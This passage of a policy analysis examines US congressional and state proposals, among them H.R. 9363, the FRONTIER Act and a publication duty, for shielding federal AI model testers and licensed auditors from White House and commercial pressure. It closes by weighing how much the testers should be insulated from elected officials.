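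The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the Center's current appropriation. Authorisation only sets what Congress may spend, so the Center would still have to ask for the money every year. Obernolte told Kratsios at a July hearing that the true need was "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported. He had offered an amendment for that sum in committee and then withdrawn it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the figure to "undermine future progress on the bill", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the difficulty to a House procedural rule that at the time capped what a new bill could authorise at $20 million.

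The bill would let the Center pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns. That would help, but 15 is few for an office with so many duties, and Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit. The whole law would expire after five years, which would give the Center's opponents a chance to bargain over its future then.

The full House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 9363 by early December. Transformer argues that codification would at least make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the Center. This is true, but according to the same article, the Center has been sidelined and isn't under threat. Nobody in the administration is known to be trying to abolish it, which is what the bill would best protect against.

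### Moving it to another department

Some lawmakers have considered moving the Center out of the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's two unnamed sources. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, and an office that finds faults in American products can get in the way of that. The sources mentioned the Energy, State and War departments as possible alternatives. H.R. 9363 would go less far, allowing but not requiring the Secretary to study whether the Center should become a separate agency within Commerce or join another agency there.

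The secretaries of these departments all answer to the same president, so a move would change who the Center reports to without protecting it. Leaving Commerce would still separate the Center from a secretary whose sons' firm has held a large position in Nvidia. Moving to the War Department, the administration's name for the Pentagon, would put it under the department that blacklisted Anthropic. The strongest case is for Energy, which has supercomputers and experience with classified weapons research. Contractors run nearly all of Energy's national laboratories, so although the secretary controls the contracts, he cannot simply fire the scientists.

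In July, Transformer predicted that the Center would not leave NIST any time soon. If the October report about three senior staff is right, the White House has since found a quicker way to change whom they report to, without needing a new law.

### Outside auditors with a government licence

Another approach is to have private organisations audit AI developers and have the government oversee those organisations. In June 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the Center would license "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers. The Center would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and could also charge fees to the auditors and the developers. The fees would make it less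 dependent on the annual budget, but part of its income would then come from the companies it tests. The draft also protects whistleblowers who work for AI companies but has no equivalent protection for government testers.

The draft failed mainly because of a clause that would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the floor set by state laws "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

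Obernolte and Trahan kept the auditors in a narrower bill they introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their plans are good enough. That organisation would report at least every six months.

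These reports would be hard for an official to suppress. The licensed auditor would send each one to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a reason for each redaction. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive the reports, and could sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million a day. If an administration wanted to protect a friendly company, attorneys general from the other party might therefore still sue that company. The administration could delay the states' lawsuits by filing a federal one over the same violation, which would put them on hold.

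The weak point is the licensing of auditors. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would grant licences and could revoke them on grounds that include technology having made an auditor's methods obsolete. AI changes so fast that an official could say this about almost any auditor, including one that had just published damaging findings about a company the president favours. Expert panels would advise on licences. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether the auditors were independent of the AI industry, but not on whether they were independent of the government.

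The bill's supporters like its flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls it the most promising legislative proposal so far for frontier AI, partly because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that competing auditors will improve their methods and that the government can remove auditors whose work fails.

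The FRONTIER Act would also regulate emergency orders like the one that took Anthropic's models offline. The Secretary could suspend a model after finding an imminent risk of a catastrophe, which the bill defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy of the order. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way.

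If those rules had applied in June, Howard Lutnick would have had to explain himself. But he relied on export controls, citing the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same and claim that the limits don't cover the case. The Secretary would need a technical assessment only if the department had already published methods for one. He would also have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice.

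The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By December Trahan was rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte.

### Compulsory reviews by the National Security Agency

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release.

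This bill would end developers' power to refuse a test, which no other bill in this group does, but it would do very little to limit political control. The president chooses the NSA's director, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no public report. An official with a grudge could do more damage with a binding recommendation than with a voluntary review.

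The bill's time limit would protect a company from an endless review, but it would also give an administration a less visible way to help one. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. Officials could therefore favour a company by leaving its review unfinished, without having to sign anything or change a finding. The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

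### A duty to publish

None of these bills would require the Center to publish its evaluations of American models, even though the reported order to stop publishing is the clearest case of White House control over the testers' work.

Congress could fill this gap by borrowing from the FRONTIER Act. The Center would publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 30 days of a model's release, describe and justify anything it left out, and keep the full version for five years. A public log of the models under test, with dates but no results, would require even less of officials. Such a log would have shown outsiders in the summer of 2026 how many reports were missing.

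A duty to publish would not stop an official from cutting a test short or asking for milder wording in the draft. It might encourage both, because an official who can't stop a report has more reason to influence its contents. Some developers might also lend their models for less time. But a missed publication deadline is easy to see, and a future inspector general or committee chair could ask about it without relying on a leak.

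### Can Congress protect the director's job?

The Supreme Court has made a fixed term a much weaker safeguard against a repeat of the case in which a director lasted four days. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind many independent agencies. The majority reasoned that all executive power belongs to the president, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf.

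On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a testing office founded in 2023 cannot claim.

The law might treat the Center's director differently. The Secretary appoints the director and the head of NIST supervises the work, so the director is probably an "inferior officer", if the law counts the job as an office at all. *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress can protect inferior officers from being fired. Earlier rulings had allowed it for those with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A director who borrows models, tests them and reports the results comes fairly close to that description, although anyone who runs an office has some administrative authority.

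The legal case for protecting the Center's director from being fired weakens as the Center's powers grow. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Licensing auditors, as the Great American AI Act would have the Center do, probably fits that description, though it isn't clear that voluntary testing does. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving the Center power over private parties and preventing the president from firing its director.

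A fixed term without protection from removal would not prevent early dismissal. Erika McEntarfer, for example, lost her job at the Bureau of Labor Statistics before her term ended. Senate confirmation would be legally safer and would make each replacement public, but it would be slow.

Congress could instead put several people in charge of the body and require some of its minority-party members to agree before it acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that rules like this can stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all, and a testing body may have only two weeks with a model. H.R. 9363, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act avoid these problems by leaving the key appointment to the Secretary, but this does not protect testing from partisan control.

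### Auditors beyond the White House's reach

State law offers the most independence from a president. An auditor working under a state law could report to a governor or attorney general, whom the president does not appoint and can't dismiss. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed a frontier model safety bill in 2026. In California, SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor, but SB 813 proposed state-approved private verification bodies and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

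States have their own politics, and an attorney general who is running for governor may sue an unpopular company to win votes. The federal government can also pressure a state before it passes a law. Utah's AI safety bill died in the state senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress could remove this protection. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named the Illinois, California and New York laws as examples of state laws that impose such duties. Her rewrite would leave stricter state laws in place. That matters a good deal for independence because, under the original version, a single federal official would license every auditor who performs the audits the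 law requires.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop over months and see versions that are never released to the public, whereas the Center usually gets access to a model shortly before release. But the evaluator would work alongside the people under review and could lose access if the company changed its mind. The most important term of the arrangement is whether the evaluator can publish findings without the company's permission.

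At the end of the same month, Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police". Its external auditors would depend on both the companies and the White House, because each company picks its own auditor and the Super Intelligence Force meets the companies to review their progress. An auditor who found a serious problem might disappoint both the client and the White House.

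### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who works for the company depends on the company's approval rather than the president's. Suppose two licensed auditors examine similar models, and one reports a serious weakness in three audits out of ten while the other does so in one out of ten. A company with a launch approaching reads both firms' published summaries and hires the second. It pays a flat fee and never asks for a favourable result. After a few years, the first firm has lost most of its clients or relaxed its standards.

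The FRONTIER Act would address the crude version of this problem. In the yearly compliance audits, the developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the result. Licensed organisations would have to show that they were independent of the industry. But the developer would still choose among the auditors, which is enough to produce the outcome described above. The bill would also protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. That protection may be needed to attract enough firms, but it also gives them less to lose by being lenient.

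Commercial pressure is also more consistent in direction than political pressure. A client almost always wants a clean report, while an administration may want a friend's model to look safe or an opponent's to look dangerous, and an election can reverse those preferences.

Concern for their reputation could instead push auditors to be strict. If hospitals and insurers trusted only strict auditors, developers would have a reason to hire strict ones. This works best when bad audits come to light quickly. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient auditor could look competent for ten years.

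The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job, so that developers would not choose their own. The memo compares this with the auditing of public companies, but the proposal goes further, since public companies normally choose their own accountants. The memo also slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rely "entirely" on developers and the vendors they select, since the Center and UK AISI have both found flaws in American models.

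In their memo, Caroline Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia cite *Slaughter* as a reason to rely on private auditors, because they expect the ruling to erode neutral technical oversight by government agencies. But the clearinghouse they propose would also be a federal body with an appointed head. An official who controlled which auditor each company got could send the strictest one to a company the president disliked. A lottery among qualified auditing firms would remove most of that discretion.

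The opt-in fee is a bigger difficulty, because a developer that expects a bad audit can decline to join unless a law or its customers require it to. The clearinghouse is still only a proposal in a memo.

### The proposals against the five levers

The table shows how far each proposal would stop federal officials from using a given lever to influence the tests or audits that the proposal covers. A "yes" for auditors outside the federal government does not mean that the Center itself would be protected.

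| Proposal | Mandate | Appointments | Money | Publication | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Mostly; sets duties in law | No | Slightly; Congress still decides yearly | Slightly; director may publish | Slightly; adds a direct line upward |
| Another department | No | No | No | No | No; replaces one secretary with another |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Mostly; sets duties in law | No | Partly; adds fees | No duty on the Center | No |
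| FRONTIER Act | Partly; officials write the audit rules | No; officials license auditors | Yes; developers pay | Mostly; redactions allowed | Partly; states can receive reports |
| American AI Security Act | Partly; requires reviews | No | No | No known duty | No |
| Duty to publish | No | No | No | Yes, for finished tests | No |
| Senate-confirmed director | No | Partly; removal still possible | No | No | No |
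| Evaluation clearinghouse | Partly | Partly; depends on who runs it | Mostly; fees from companies | Unclear | Partly |
| State audit laws | Yes, unless Congress overrides them | Yes | Yes | Depends on the state | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes; company sets terms | Yes; company agrees to them | Yes | Depends on the contract | Yes |
| Accord auditors | Partly; White House reviews progress | Yes; company chooses | Yes; company pays | No known duty | Partly |

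Combining H.R. 9363 with a duty to publish would protect the mandate and the results, and adding state audits would provide a second opinion that no federal official could suppress. The gaps in appointments would remain, and after *Slaughter* Congress may not be able to do much about them.

### Should anyone be able to direct the testers?

If Congress managed to block all five levers, the Center would choose its own subjects, keep its director, receive its money automatically and publish whatever it liked. But elected officials might then stop listening to it, because even the president couldn't make it answer his questions. They could ask the NSA for a second opinion instead, or call a friendly company, as they seem to have done with Anthropic's Fable.

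An insulated testing body might also develop politics of its own. The people who can test frontier models come from a small field, and many of them share strong views about how dangerous AI is. Some NIST staff objected to Paul Christiano's appointment for roughly this reason. Insulation would protect whatever views the staff held when the law took effect. If they spent three years on a danger that most voters considered remote, and ignored fraud or discrimination, voters would have no way to correct it. Conservatives made the same complaint about the Biden administration's interest in bias.

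Outside review would help. In its earlier memo on a larger Center, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Government Accountability Office assess the body after three years and that the National Academies examine its scientific rigour. Reviewers can identify a skewed choice of tests but can't order a different one, and someone should have that power.

The objection is strong against insulating the mandate and the budget, because choosing which dangers to look for and how much to spend on looking is the ordinary work of elected governments. It is much weaker against protecting publication, because after the testers publish a summary, a president can still allow the launch, overrule the advice or tell the Center in writing to study something else next year. Publication would also expose testers with an agenda, since other specialists could criticise their methods and Congress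 could see what they had neglected. If lawmakers can protect only one thing in 2027, it should probably be publication.
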